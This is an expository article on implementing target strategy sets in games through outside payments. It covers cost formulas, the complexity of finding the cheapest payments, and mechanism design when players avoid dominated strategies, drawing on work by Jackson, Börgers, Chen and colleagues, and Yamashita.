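The target is s1 or s3 for Player 1, and t1 for Player 2. Without payments, Player 1's undominated strategies are s1 and s2, since s1 weakly dominates s3. Player 2's choice never affects Player 2's payoff, so both t1 and t2 are undominated.

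*Game Implementation* gives two implementations that are not exact, at costs of 1.1 and 1. The following payments have those costs. The party promises Player 1 a payment of 1 at (s1, t1), which raises the payoffs of s1 to 2 and 1. Now s1 ties with s2 against t1 and beats it against t2, and it still dominates s3. Player 2 also needs a reason to prefer t1. If the party promises Player 2 0.1 at (s1, t1), it will owe 1.1 in total. If it promises the 0.1 at (s2, t1) instead, t1 still dominates t2, but the party owes only 1 because Player 1 never uses s2.

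In both cases Player 1 is left with only s1, although s3 was also acceptable. The rest of this game's analysis adds to Chen and colleagues' example, and readers can check it from the tables alone.

To keep s3 undominated, the party can add a small promise ε to Player 1 at (s3, t2). The game then looks like this.

| | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 2, 1 | 1, 1 |
| **s2** | 2, 1.1 | 0, 1 |
| **s3** | 0, 0 | 1 + ε, 0 |

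Here s1 weakly dominates s2, as before. Nothing dominates s3 because it is the best reply to t2. Player 2 still prefers t1 because of the extra 0.1 against s2. The undominated strategies are s1 and s3 for Player 1 and t1 for Player 2, which is exactly the target. The party owes 1 if Player 1 chooses s1 and nothing if Player 1 chooses s3, so the cost is 1.

No implementation of this target, exact or not, can cost less, so requiring exactness does not raise the cost in this game. Strategy s2 gives Player 1 a payoff of 2 against t1, and some undominated strategy must dominate it. If that strategy is s1, the party must pay at least 1 at (s1, t1), and if it is s3, the party must pay at least 2 at (s3, t1).

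### The order of deletion

The extra freedom is of little value, though. Against t1, Player 1 gets 0 from s3 and 2 from s1, so s3 makes sense only if Player 1 thinks Player 2 might choose t2. The payments give Player 2 a reason never to choose t2, and if Player 1 works this out, s3 is no longer reasonable.

Exactness therefore depends on how many rounds of deletion the players carry out, and in which order.

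| Deletion procedure | Player 1 keeps | Player 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|
| One round, all dominated strategies together | s1, s3 | t1 |
| Repeated rounds, all dominated strategies together | s1 | t1 |
| t2 first, then as far as possible | s1, s2 | t1 |
| s2 first, then as far as possible | s1, s3 | t1, t2 |

If t2 is deleted first, s1 and s2 tie at 2, so Player 1 may choose s2, which lies outside the target. If s2 is deleted first, Player 2 no longer has a reason to prefer t1, so t2 stays. In these two orders, the payments do not meet even the looser standard. The ties cause this failure, because each player has a reason to avoid their undesired strategy only while the other player might still use theirs.

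The party can fix this by replacing the ties with small strict advantages. To secure (s1, t1) alone, it promises Player 1 a payment of 1 + ε at (s1, t1) and ε at (s1, t2), and promises Player 2 ε for choosing t1, whatever Player 1 does. Then s1 strictly dominates s2 and s3, and t1 strictly dominates t2. Deleting other strategies cannot undo strict dominance, so every order of deletion ends at (s1, t1), and the party owes 1 + 2ε.

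The party has to make s1 and s3 equally good against t1 so that the whole target survives every order of deletion. It promises Player 1 a payment of 1 + ε at (s1, t1) and 2 + ε at (s3, t1), and again promises Player 2 ε for playing t1.

| | t1 | t2 |
|---|---|---|
| **s1** | 2 + ε, 1 + ε | 1, 1 |
| **s2** | 2, 1 + ε | 0, 1 |
| **s3** | 2 + ε, ε | 1, 0 |

Player 1 is now indifferent between s1 and s3 in both columns, and both strategies strictly dominate s2. Whatever the order of deletion, s1, s3 and t1 remain. The party owes 1 + 2ε if Player 1 chooses s1 and 2 + 2ε if Player 1 chooses s3, so the cost is 2 + 2ε, about twice that of the one-round version. The extra payment keeps both s1 and s3 open to Player 1 even after Player 1 reasons about Player 2.

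These sums are slightly above the minimum. Deleting weakly dominated strategies from a finite game never creates a Nash equilibrium, so if repeated deletion leaves only (s1, t1), that profile must already be an equilibrium of the game with payments. Player 1 could get 2 by switching to s2, so the party must pay at least 1 at (s1, t1). If s1 and s3 both remain against t1, they must give player 1 the same payoff. Both profiles are then equilibria, and the party must pay at least 2 at (s3, t1).

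The party can reach the lower limit of 2 by allowing only one order of deletion. It promises Player 1 exactly 1 at (s1, t1) and 2 at (s3, t1), and promises Player 2 0.1 at each of (s1, t1) and (s2, t2). At the start, t2 does better than t1 against s2, so the players cannot delete t2 before s2. Once s2 is gone, t1 weakly dominates t2, and deletion leaves the whole target. The party owes 1.1 at (s1, t1) and 2 at (s3, t1). A similar arrangement secures (s1, t1) alone for 1. It promises Player 1 a payment of 1 at (s1, t1) and 0.1 at (s3, t2), and Player 2 a payment of 0.1 at each of (s2, t2) and (s3, t1), so the players must delete s2, t2 and s3 in that order. Both arrangements fail if the players stop after one round, because by then they have deleted only s2. The payments that use strict dominance work for any number of rounds.

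Deng and colleagues remark without proof that one round and repeated rounds of deletion are equivalent for k-implementation. For strict dominance and the looser standard, this holds because the party can make all the deletions happen in the first round. Suppose repeated deletion ends at some set inside the target. Each deleted strategy does worse than some survivor against the surviving strategies of the other players. The party can promise the survivors large sums against the other players' deleted strategies, and these promises cost nothing. One round then removes every strategy that previously took several. The equivalence does not extend to exact implementation, because a strategy that survives one round may not survive the next. In the three-by-two game, the price of the whole target is 1 if players delete once and 2 if they continue.

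### Building the payments

In a finite game, some undominated strategy dominates every dominated one. So if payments implement O exactly, a desired strategy dominates each undesired one. The party can therefore start by choosing, for each undesired strategy of player i, the desired strategy that is to dominate it. Let D(o) be the undesired strategies it assigns to the desired strategy o. If the others play a combination o_−i from the target, the least the party can pay player i for o is

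V_i(o, o_−i) = max{0, max over x in D(o) of [U_i(x, o_−i) − U_i(o, o_−i)]}.

When the target is a single profile z, the party assigns all of player i's other strategies to z_i, and the formula gives d_i(z), the player's gain from deviating alone. In the three-by-two game, the party can assign s2 to s1, which requires a payment of 1, or to s3, which requires a payment of 2.

Only these payments count towards the cost. If the others play a combination that includes an undesired strategy, the party can promise player i any amount for each desired strategy, and it promises enough to make every desired strategy better than every undesired one against that combination.

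The party still has to keep desired strategies from dominating one another. In Eidenbenz and colleagues' algorithm, the party promises an unlimited sum for playing any desired strategy against any undesired combination of opponents' strategies. In the three-by-two game, this makes s1 and s3 equally good against t2, while s1 remains better against t1. So s1 dominates s3, and the payments implement only (s1, t1).

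Chen and colleagues report a flaw in that algorithm and build the payments differently. They match each desired strategy with a different undesired combination of the other players' strategies. The party promises the player enough for playing the desired strategy against that combination to make it the only best reply, so nothing dominates it. This requires at least as many undesired opposing combinations as the player has desired strategies. The three-by-two game does not meet this requirement, because Player 1 has two desired strategies and Player 2 has only one undesired strategy, t2. Chen and colleagues claim their repair only for a large class of games.

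The promise of ε at (s3, t2) suggests a way round the shortage, which is again an addition to their paper. Each player's desired strategies can be ranked by their total payoff, payments included, against all the opposing combinations in the target. Large promised payments at one undesired opposing combination can then reverse this ranking, so that strategies with a lower total do better there and strategies with equal totals do equally well. Against every other undesired combination, payments can make all the player's desired strategies equally good. If one desired strategy is at least as good as another throughout the target and better somewhere in it, its total is higher, so it does worse against the chosen combination and does not dominate the other. One undesired opposing combination for each player is therefore enough.

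*Instability and Efficiency of Non-cooperative Games* (2024) studies an outside party with a limit κ on what it can offer, and points out that the party may have to promise large payments at other outcomes even when it pays nothing at the target. As κ rises, the efficiency the party can achieve never falls, but it can jump. A small increase in the party's credibility may thus let it use promises that would cost it nothing but were previously too large to be credible.

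### Why finding the cheapest payments is hard

Computing the payments is easy once the party has assigned each undesired strategy to a desired one, but there can be many possible assignments. If two players each have five desired and five undesired strategies, there are 3,125 assignments for each player and almost ten million combinations. The party cannot find the best assignment for each player separately, because the cost depends on what it owes both of them at the same profile.

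Monderer and Tennenholtz's 2004 algorithm goes wrong at this point. They claimed that it finds the cheapest exact implementation in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. They assumed that no desired strategy dominates another in the original game, which excludes the three-by-two game. The algorithm pays Player 1 the same sum at every profile in the target and raises that sum until the undesired strategies are dominated. It then does the same for Player 2. Eidenbenz and colleagues found a game in which the algorithm returns a cost of 5 although 3 is enough. A simple game with the same two costs shows why.

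| | L | R | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **b** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |
| **x** | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The target strategies are a and b for Player 1 and L and R for Player 2. To make x dominated, the party has to pay 3 to Player 1 for a or b against L, and to make y dominated it has to pay 2 to Player 2 for L or R against b. The algorithm pays both sums at all four target profiles, so it always pays 5. But the party could pay Player 1 only at (a, L) and Player 2 only at (b, R). This also implements the target exactly, provided the party keeps b and L undominated with suitable promises for when the other player chooses x or y. The party never owes both sums at once, so the cost is 3.

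Monderer and Tennenholtz also claimed that the looser problem, whether a target has an implementation at a cost of at most k, is NP-hard. If any NP-hard problem has a polynomial algorithm, so does every problem whose solutions are easy to check, a possibility known as P = NP that most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turned each logical formula into a game. It was meant to show that the game has an implementation at a cost of 2 exactly when some choice of truth values satisfies the formula. Eidenbenz and colleagues showed that such implementations also exist for formulas that no choice of truth values satisfies. That left neither a correct algorithm nor a correct hardness proof. They conjectured that both problems are NP-hard.

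They could prove hardness for a different measure of cost. If every undominated profile is equally likely, the party may care about its average payment instead of its largest. In the one-round exact implementation of the three-by-two game, for example, the average is 0.5. Their proof starts from the set-cover problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every element of a list. In the corresponding game, a payment of 1 lets the strategy for one set dominate the strategies for all its elements. Finding the lowest average payment therefore also finds the smallest collection of sets.

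In 2016, Deng and colleagues returned to the largest payment. They proved that the looser problem is NP-hard for six-player games, and for two-player games if mixed strategies count as dominators. They left open the case of two players and pure dominators.

Chen and colleagues settled that case and showed that the looser problem is NP-hard for two players even when the party has no money to spend. Their proof uses a covering problem, described here with people and teams. Each team has three members, and each person belongs to three teams. The task is to choose teams so that every person is in exactly one chosen team.

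In the corresponding game, a player can name a person alone or with one of that person's teams. The target allows only choices that include a team, so the party has to make naming a person alone a dominated strategy. Suppose Player 1 names Ann alone. The payoff is 2 if Player 2 names Ann with any of her teams, and 1 if Player 2 names one of Ann's teammates with a team that includes Ann. Naming Ann with the red team gives the same payoffs, but only when Player 2 also names the red team.

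With no money, the party can make up the difference only at profiles that do not occur. So for "Ann, red" to dominate "Ann", Player 2 must have no undominated choice that names Ann with any other team, or that names a teammate of hers with another team that includes her. All three members of the red team must therefore be assigned to it. Player 2 gets 1 for naming the next person on the list after the one Player 1 names with a team, so the players cannot settle on a few people and ignore the rest. The teams that remain then solve the covering problem. Conversely, every solution to the covering problem gives the party a set of payments that cost nothing.

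Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is choosing which desired strategy should dominate each undesired one, because the problem remains hard even when there is no money to divide up. They also proved that exact implementation is NP-hard for two players. This confirmed Eidenbenz and colleagues' conjecture and means that, unless P = NP, there is no polynomial-time algorithm of the kind announced in 2004.

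### Smaller games and approximations

NP-hardness concerns games of unlimited size. If the numbers of players and strategies are small constants, so is the number of assignments, and a computer can try them all and keep the cheapest. Chen and colleagues' repaired version of the algorithm by Eidenbenz and colleagues covers this case, and they describe it as the first non-trivial, correctly proved algorithm for implementing strategies.

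Limiting each player to a few strategies does not make the problem easy to solve if there are many players. The full payoff table becomes enormous, so Chen and colleagues consider games in which each player's payoff depends on only a few others, such as neighbours in a network. The looser problem stays NP-hard even if each player has two strategies and depends on only three others. Chen and colleagues leave open the cases where each player depends on two others or the network is a tree.

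For larger games, Deng and colleagues approximate the minimum cost by limiting what the party may owe each player separately, instead of the total it may owe at any one profile. They can write this version as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem that existing software can solve. With n players, the solution costs at most n times the true minimum. The 2004 algorithm in effect treated these two measures of cost as the same. In the game with a, b and x, the separate limits are 3 and 2, which add up to 5, while the true cost is 3.

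In random games, the gap was usually small. Deng and colleagues tested the program on 500 such games with two players, ten strategies each, and targets of at most five strategies per player. When only pure strategies counted as dominators, the program's cost was on average 0.8% higher than the true minimum found by exhaustive search. The program took about 0.09 seconds for games with ten strategies per player and 216 seconds for games with 70, while exhaustive search took 580 seconds on average with only nine. These results are a poor guide to games with the tightly linked choices used in the hardness proofs, where the approximation could be much worse.

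Deng and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for their version of the problem in supermodular games, where each player's strategies are ordered and a higher choice becomes more attractive when others choose higher. The target must be an unbroken range of strategies for each player. They show that the party then never has to consider leaving out a strategy in the middle of a range, so there are few enough candidate sets to check one by one.

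### Sets that cost nothing

A single profile can be implemented at no cost if and only if it is a Nash equilibrium. Chen and colleagues extend this result to sets of strategies. The condition follows from the payment formula, which gives zero everywhere when, for each undesired strategy x of a player, that player has a desired strategy that does at least as well as x against every combination of the others' desired strategies. If everyone else stays within the set, no player then gains by leaving it. Chen and colleagues regard this as a basic property of self-enforcing sets of strategies and give morality as an example.

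Suppose the police chief wants the two bank robbers not to stay silent, but doesn't mind whether each testifies or confesses. If the other robber testifies or confesses, staying silent gives 0, while testifying gives 1 against testimony and 0 against confession. Testifying therefore does at least as well as staying silent, and the condition holds. Without promises, testifying would dominate confessing, so to implement the set exactly the chief has to keep confession undominated. He promises each robber freedom and a reward worth one more year for confessing while the other stays silent. In that case confession gives 5 and testimony gives 4. Neither robber stays silent, so the chief pays nothing. But a robber who realises that the other will not stay silent has no reason to confess, since testifying does as well against confession and better against testimony.

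The party can quickly check whether a given set meets the condition by comparing each undesired strategy with the desired ones. Chen and colleagues believed that the whole zero-cost problem was easy until they found their hardness proof. The problem is hard because a target can fail the condition while a smaller set inside it passes. In the congestion game, suppose the party wants Player 1 on the fast service and does not mind what Player 2 does. This target fails because Player 1 would rather use the slow service when Player 2 is on the fast one. The smaller set with Player 2 on the slow service passes because it is an equilibrium. The number of smaller sets grows exponentially with the number of strategies, and by the zero-budget proof there is no quick general way to find one that passes unless P = NP. For exact implementation at no cost, the party has to check only the target, provided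 each player faces at least one undesired opposing combination.

A similar problem is to move players from one equilibrium to another at the lowest cost. *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition* (2023) studies this in games between one row player and several column players. It proves that deciding whether the move can be made at zero cost is NP-hard, again by reduction from a covering problem with sets of three. Finding the cheapest transition takes polynomial time if either the number of column players or the number of their strategies is fixed.

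A designer can avoid the search by targeting a single profile. *Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (2026) does this for a system combining on-demand self-driving vehicles with public transit, and constructs payments that make the target strategy dominant for every agent. The price formula then gives the minimum cost of implementing that profile, although a target that allowed more profiles might have been cheaper.

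## Relying only on players to avoid dominated strategies

A designer who writes the rules of a game chooses which messages exist, whereas an interested party that can only promise payments must accept the game's existing strategies. The designer can therefore add a message just to dominate another message or keep one undominated. Suppose the designer assumes only that nobody uses a weakly dominated message. Each player knows their own preferences, discards weakly dominated messages once, and may send any that remain.

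When players may have any preferences and the designer cannot use money, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that only dictatorial rules can be implemented in dominant strategies if three or more outcomes are possible. The assumption that players avoid dominated strategies applies to many more mechanisms, because in a finite mechanism every player has an undominated message even if they have no dominant one.

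### Why direct mechanisms no longer suffice

The revelation principle fails for undominated strategies because removing one player's unused messages can change which of another player's messages are dominated. Suppose Player 1 has the following payoffs and Player 2 never uses z.

| | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s** | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| **t** | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **u** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

With z in place, s weakly dominates t, and u is undominated because it is the best reply to z. If the designer removes z, s and t always give Player 1 the same payoff, so Player 1 may start using t. Removing z also makes s dominate u, so Player 1 stops using u. The first change, which Carroll warns about, can bring back outcomes that the original mechanism excluded, so a working mechanism may need messages that nobody ever sends.

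### Jackson's endless chains

Jackson (1992), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies*, proved that such messages let a designer implement almost any target. Sen presents an example of Jackson's with two players and two outcomes, a and b. Player 2 always prefers a. Player 1 may prefer either, and the target is whichever outcome Player 1 likes less. Player 1's dominant strategy in the direct mechanism is to lie, but the following mechanism implements the target. Player 1 chooses a row and Player 2 a column, and each has infinitely many messages.

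| | M | C1 | C2 | C3 | … | D1 | D2 | D3 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **P** | b | a | a | a | … | a | a | a | … |
| **P1** | b | a | a | a | … | b | b | b | … |
| **P2** | b | b | a | a | … | b | b | b | … |
| **…** | | | | | | | | | |
| **Q** | a | b | b | b | … | b | b | b | … |
| **Q1** | a | a | a | a | … | a | b | b | … |
| **Q2** | a | a | a | a | … | a | a | b | … |
| **…** | | | | | | | | | |

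Suppose Player 1 prefers a. P gives a against everything except M, so it dominates P1, P2 and the rest of that chain. Q1 dominates Q, Q2 dominates Q1, and so on without end, so every message in the Q chain is dominated. Nothing dominates P, because each message in the Q chain gives b against the later D columns, so P is the only undominated message.

If Player 1 prefers b, the two chains swap roles. Q gives b against everything except M and dominates Q1, Q2 and so on. P1 dominates P, P2 dominates P1, and so on without end, so Q is Player 1's only undominated message. For Player 2, each C column dominates the one before it, and C1 dominates every D column. Nothing dominates M, the only column that gives a against Q, so Player 2 sends M. The result is b when Player 1 prefers a, and a when Player 1 prefers b.

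Jackson's theorem extends this trick. If the designer may use any mechanism and preferences meet a basic condition, every social choice correspondence can be implemented in undominated strategies.

Few economists take this as good news. In the example, a Player 1 who prefers a and expects M knows that P leads to b, while Q and every later message in its chain lead to a. The prediction that Player 1 sends P rests on each message in the Q chain having a better one after it. But the chain has no best message, so a player who gives up Q1 for Q2 has the same reason to give up Q2. Jackson calls this "tail-chasing". The same problem arises in the game of naming a number below 1.

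### Bounded mechanisms and strategy-resistance

To fix this problem, Jackson required mechanisms to be bounded, meaning that any message dominated for a given type is dominated by a message that is undominated for that type. Every finite mechanism is bounded, and so are some infinite ones. The mechanism in the example is not bounded, because when Player 1 prefers a, only later messages in the Q chain dominate Q, and each of those is dominated too.

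Requiring the mechanism to be bounded restores incentive constraints. Suppose a bounded mechanism fully implements a correspondence F, and let a be an acceptable outcome at the type profile θ. Some profile of undominated messages leads to a. Now change player i's type to θ_i′ and hold the other players' types and messages fixed.

- If player i's message is still undominated, a must be acceptable at the new profile too.
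- If not, some undominated message dominates it. Sending that message leads to an outcome b that type θ_i′ likes at least as much as a, and b must be acceptable at the new profile.

Either way, F(θ_i′, θ_−i) contains an outcome that type θ_i′ likes at least as much as a. Jackson calls this condition strategy-resistance. A player who lies about their type may change the set of acceptable outcomes, but no outcome in the new set is better for them than the best one in the set they would get by telling the truth.

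A social choice function selects one outcome at each profile, so strategy-resistance reduces to strategy-proofness. A designer who wants to implement such a function with a bounded mechanism therefore gains nothing by moving from dominant to undominated strategies.

Even fewer functions can be implemented if players avoid only strictly dominated messages. When three voters choose between two options by majority, a vote for the option one likes less is weakly but not strictly dominated, because it changes nothing when the other two voters agree. Tilman Börgers proved in 1995 that when players avoid only strictly dominated messages, finite mechanisms without chance can implement only dictatorial functions. He assumed that every outcome can be chosen, that no player is indifferent between two outcomes, and that the possible profiles include all those where everyone has the same ranking. His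 proof left open whether lotteries could help. Thirty years later, Xiong (2025), in *Börgers's Open Question Resolved*, proved that they cannot when players delete dominated messages only once.

Xiong's proof considers the messages that lead to some outcome z with certainty for at least one choice of messages by the other players. When everyone ranks z first, none of these messages is strictly dominated, since each sometimes gives the best possible result. Every combination of them must therefore lead to z. If no player were a dictator, every message of every player could lead to every outcome, so the same combination of messages would have to produce all the outcomes at once, which is impossible.

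A correspondence can be strategy-resistant even when no strategy-proof function selects from it. The energy authority's correspondence is an example. If Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, oil and gas are both acceptable. The best Bob can hope for is oil, which he would also get by claiming to be impatient. The best Alice can hope for is gas, which she would also get by claiming to be patient. The other cases are similar.

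But strategy-resistance is not sufficient for implementation by a bounded mechanism, as Ohseto showed in 1994 for the outcomes of plurality voting. The authority's target in the energy example cannot be implemented this way either. Suppose a bounded mechanism did implement it.

1. No message can be undominated for both types of Alice, because against an impatient Bob it would have to lead to both oil and nuclear power. The same holds for Bob, whose message would have to lead to both nuclear power and gas against a patient Alice.
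2. Take any message that a patient Alice may send. For an impatient Alice, some undominated message A* dominates it. Against a patient Bob, the first message always leads to gas, which is an impatient Alice's favourite, so A* must always lead to gas too.
3. Take any message that an impatient Bob may send. For a patient Bob, some undominated message B* dominates it. Against an impatient Alice, the first message always leads to oil, which is a patient Bob's favourite, so B* must always lead to oil too.
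4. If Alice is impatient and Bob is patient, they may send A* and B*. The outcome would have to be both gas and oil.

No bounded mechanism can therefore implement the authority's correspondence in undominated strategies, even weakly.

### Letting the messages decide whose favourite wins

Some correspondences do much better. Suppose a designer is happy with any outcome that at least one voter ranks first. The designer can use a modulo game, in which each of n voters reports a ranking and a whole number from 1 to n. The designer adds up the numbers and divides the total by n. If the remainder is r, the reported favourite of voter r + 1 wins.

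If three voters report 2, 3 and 2, the sum is 7, the remainder when divided by 3 is 1, and the second voter's favourite wins. If the first voter had reported 1 instead, the remainder would have been 0 and the first voter's favourite would have won. Any voter who knew the others' numbers could decide the result, but they all report at the same time.

A voter's reported favourite matters only when the numbers select that voter, and a false report then denies them their favourite outcome. Reporting the true favourite with the same number therefore dominates reporting a false one. No number dominates another, because for each number there are combinations of the others' numbers where it makes the voter win and any other number would make somebody else win. The possible outcomes are exactly the voters' favourites. The mechanism is finite, has no dictator, and allows voters any strict rankings.

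This gain depends on full implementation. A designer who needs only weak implementation could let the first voter choose, since the first voter's favourite is always acceptable. Sen, Jackson and most of the work on bounded mechanisms use full implementation, while Carroll uses weak implementation.

The two standards also lead to different tests. The derivation of strategy-resistance starts from an outcome that some undominated messages produce, so under weak implementation only the outcomes that the mechanism produces need to satisfy the condition. Suppose a single player has two types. Both a and b are acceptable for the first type, but only b is acceptable for the second, which prefers a. This target is not strategy-resistant, because the second type would like to pass for the first. A mechanism that always chooses b still implements it weakly.

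Weak implementation can also go beyond dominant strategies, with guarantees that hold whatever players believe. Yamashita (2014), in *Strategic and structural uncertainties in robust implementation*, compares two designers who use finite mechanisms when players know their own preferences. One assumes only that players avoid messages strictly dominated by a pure or mixed message. The other assumes that they play some Bayesian equilibrium but knows nothing about their beliefs. Both can weakly implement exactly the same correspondences, some of which contain no strategy-proof function.

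### Compromises

A modulo game never selects an outcome that everyone ranks second. Börgers asked in 1991 whether a non-dictatorial procedure could ensure Pareto-efficient decisions when players avoid weakly dominated strategies. He was especially interested in compromises, which are Pareto-efficient outcomes that nobody ranks first. Sen explains that compromises are difficult because making a false ranking dominated seems to require a message that gives voters their true favourite, and that message may also dominate the one that would have led to a compromise.

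Börgers proved that with only two voters or only three options, no efficient rule can make a compromise the only outcome at any profile. The case of two voters and three options follows from the argument about the energy example. A compromise b is possible only if one voter ranks the options a, b, c and the other ranks them c, b, a. If b is the only outcome there, strategy-resistance and efficiency determine most of the outcomes at three nearby profiles.

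| | Voter 2: c, b, a | Voter 2: c, a, b |
|---|---|---|
| **Voter 1: a, b, c** | b | a |
| **Voter 1: a, c, b** | c | a or c |

In the top right cell, b is inefficient because both voters prefer a. The outcome cannot be c either, since a second voter with the ranking c, b, a could then get c instead of b by claiming the ranking c, a, b. The outcome must therefore be a. By the same reasoning, the outcome in the bottom left cell must be c. In the bottom right cell, both voters prefer another option to b.

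These are the energy authority's outcomes, with b replacing nuclear power, a replacing gas and c replacing oil. In the bottom right cell, the first voter again needs a message that always leads to a and the second needs one that always leads to c, so no bounded mechanism exists.

The designer can still allow a compromise alongside the voters' favourites. Börgers found that a variant of approval voting, in which voters name the options they approve of, implements the whole Pareto correspondence with three options but not with four or more. Mukherjee, Muto and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation in undominated strategies by bounded mechanisms*, showed that when voters have strict rankings, some bounded mechanism implements the Pareto correspondence for any number of options.

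They start from a modulo game and add messages. In Sen's description, a Blue message can give a player their favourite, while a Green one can lead to a compromise and sometimes does better than Blue. The following, much simpler mechanism shows how this can work for the four profiles above. The first voter chooses a row.

| | Blue 1 | Blue 2 | Green 1 | Green 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Blue 1** | a | c | a | c |
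| **Blue 2** | c | a | c | a |
| **Green 1** | a | c | b | b |
| **Green 2** | c | a | b | b |

Two Greens lead to b. Otherwise a wins if the numbers match and c wins if they differ.

If the first voter ranks b last, Blue 1 dominates Green 1. They lead to the same outcomes against Blue, but against Green, Blue 1 leads to a or c while Green 1 leads to b. Likewise, Blue 2 dominates Green 2. If the first voter ranks b second, nothing dominates Green 1. Against Green 2, Green 1 leads to b, while Blue 1 leads to c. Against Blue 1, Green 1 leads to a, while Blue 2 and Green 2 lead to c. The same is true of the second voter with a and c exchanged.

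So b can occur only if both voters rank it second, the only case where it is efficient. At each of the four profiles, the possible outcomes are exactly the efficient ones. But when both voters rank b second, the designer cannot prevent them from choosing Blue and ending up with a or c.

Mukherjee, Muto and Ramaekers (2017), in *Implementation in Undominated Strategies with Partially Honest Agents*, assume that players prefer to be more truthful whenever lying does not get them a better outcome. Under this extra assumption, they prove that a bounded mechanism can implement a correspondence if and only if the correspondence satisfies a condition they call strong chain dominance.

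With two players, the condition takes a sequence of types for each player and requires an acceptable outcome for every pair of positions in the two sequences. Whenever one player moves to the next type in their sequence, the new type must like the new outcome at least as much as the old one. It must be possible to choose outcomes this way starting from any acceptable outcome at the first pair. In the energy example, suppose Alice starts out patient and Bob impatient, which gives nuclear power. If only Alice becomes impatient, the outcome is oil, and if only Bob becomes patient, it is gas. If both change, an impatient Alice must like the outcome at least as much as gas and a patient Bob must like it at least as much as oil, so no fuel qualifies.

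### Improving on a strategy-proof rule

With money, the designer can start from a strategy-proof rule and add outcomes that the players like less but the designer likes more. Mukherjee, Muto and Sen (2024), in *Implementation in undominated strategies with applications to auction design*, give conditions under which a finite mechanism fully implements the enlarged set. There are three:

- The correspondence is strategy-resistant.
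- For each player, the function that always selects that player's favourite acceptable outcome is strategy-proof.
- Any two types of a player rank some pair of outcomes x and y in opposite ways, and no other player ever likes x or y better than their own favourite acceptable outcome.

The energy example fails the second condition. If the authority always chose Alice's favourite acceptable fuel, a patient Bob facing an impatient Alice would get gas, but he could get oil by claiming to be impatient.

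Sen calls the third condition the flip condition and notes that it holds in most settings with money, because x and y never have to be acceptable outcomes. Suppose a bidder values an item at either 4 or 6. In x, the bidder gets the item for 5, and in y, the bidder gets nothing and pays nothing. Everyone else pays a large sum in both. The bidder prefers x if the item is worth 6 and y if it is worth 4, and everyone else dislikes both.

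In an auction with a finite list of possible values, the starting rule is the second-price auction with a reserve price, the lowest price the seller will accept. Roger Myerson showed in 1981 that a suitable reserve price maximises expected revenue in this auction when the designer regards the bidders' values as independent draws from the same distribution. The designer adds the outcome in which the highest bidder pays their full value.

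If two bidders value the item at 10 and 6 and the reserve is 5, the first bidder may win and pay either 6 or 10. The first bidder prefers to pay 6 and the second does not care, so both players' favourite selections coincide with the second-price auction, which is strategy-proof. The seller never earns less than in the second-price auction and may earn more. Sen says one correspondence outperforms another if, at every type profile, the designer likes each of its outcomes at least as much as those of the other and strictly prefers at least one.

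The same method helps pay for the road, where the pivotal mechanism left the town 30 short of the cost of 100. The designer adds a second set of payments that divides the shortfall among the residents in proportion to their gains. Dana, Eli and Fay each gain 15, so each pays 10 more.

| Resident | Value | Pivotal payment | Balanced payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 50 | 35 | 45 |
| Eli | 40 | 25 | 35 |
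| Fay | 25 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 115 | 70 | 100 |

All three prefer the pivotal payments, which are strategy-proof, so the second condition holds. The mechanism works if the possible values form a finite list from 0 to some number above 50 and never add up to exactly 100. The town then always makes the right decision about the road, and the payments sometimes cover the cost. This is consistent with Green and Laffont's proof that no strategy-proof rule can do both at every profile.

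The method also applies to matching men with women when the women's preferences are known. A matching is stable if nobody would rather be single than keep their partner and no man and woman would both rather be with each other than with their partners. All the men agree on which stable matching is best for them, and the rule that selects it is strategy-proof for the men. A designer who also cares about the women can implement the set of all stable matchings.

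None of these results shows how often the players will reach the added outcomes. A seller who expects bidders to always choose the messages that lead to the second price gains nothing from the larger mechanism.

### What a designer can guarantee

A cautious designer may judge a mechanism by its worst possible result. In *Implementation in Weakly Undominated Strategies, with Applications to Auctions and Bilateral Trade*, Yamashita (2014) gives the designer an objective, such as revenue, and a probability distribution over types. The mechanism's performance guarantee is the average, over type profiles, of the objective's value at the worst outcome that undominated messages can produce. Guaranteeing a level of performance is a form of weak implementation, with a minimum standard in place of a set of acceptable outcomes.

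It is hard to search through all mechanisms for the best guarantee, so Yamashita derives an upper limit. Suppose that the mechanism is finite, that players can opt out, and that they know their own values, which lie between 0 and 1. The guarantee cannot exceed the best that the designer could achieve with honest players and a rule that satisfies

v_i q_i(v) − p_i(v) ≥ ∫₀^{v_i} q_i(x, v_−i) dx,

where q_i is player i's chance of getting the item and p_i the payment.

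The left side is the player's gain. The right side comes from raising the player's value in small steps from zero. At the lowest value, the player has an undominated message at least as good as opting out, so the gain is at least zero. At each step up, the player has an undominated message at least as good as the one from the step before, so the gain rises by at least the increase in value times the chance of winning with the earlier message. Adding up these increases gives the integral.

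The same reasoning works on any scale of values. If a bidder wins whenever their value is above 6, then with a value of 10 they must gain at least 4, so they can pay at most 6. This is the second price if the highest rival value is 6.

Under symmetry and regularity conditions similar to Myerson's, no mechanism can guarantee the seller more expected revenue than a second-price auction with a reserve price, though the reserve may have to depend on the other bids. The enlarged auction in the previous example is consistent with this, because in its worst outcome the seller still receives only the second price.

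Yamashita finds that a second-price auction can also be optimal when a bidder's value depends on what the others know, as with an oil field. Bidders then have no dominant strategy, but they can still rule out some bids. If a bidder knows only that the item is worth between 1 and 2 to them, bids outside that range are dominated, while any bid inside it may be undominated. For trade between one seller and one buyer, posting a fixed price gives the best guarantee of total surplus if pairs with more to gain from trading contribute more to expected surplus.

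Yamashita's limit is not always achievable. Suppose the designer thinks two cases are equally likely. In one, the seller's cost is 0 and the buyer's value is 1/3. In the other, the cost is 2/3 and the value is 1. Trade is worth 1/3 in both cases, and the limit is also 1/3, so it does not rule out that they always trade.

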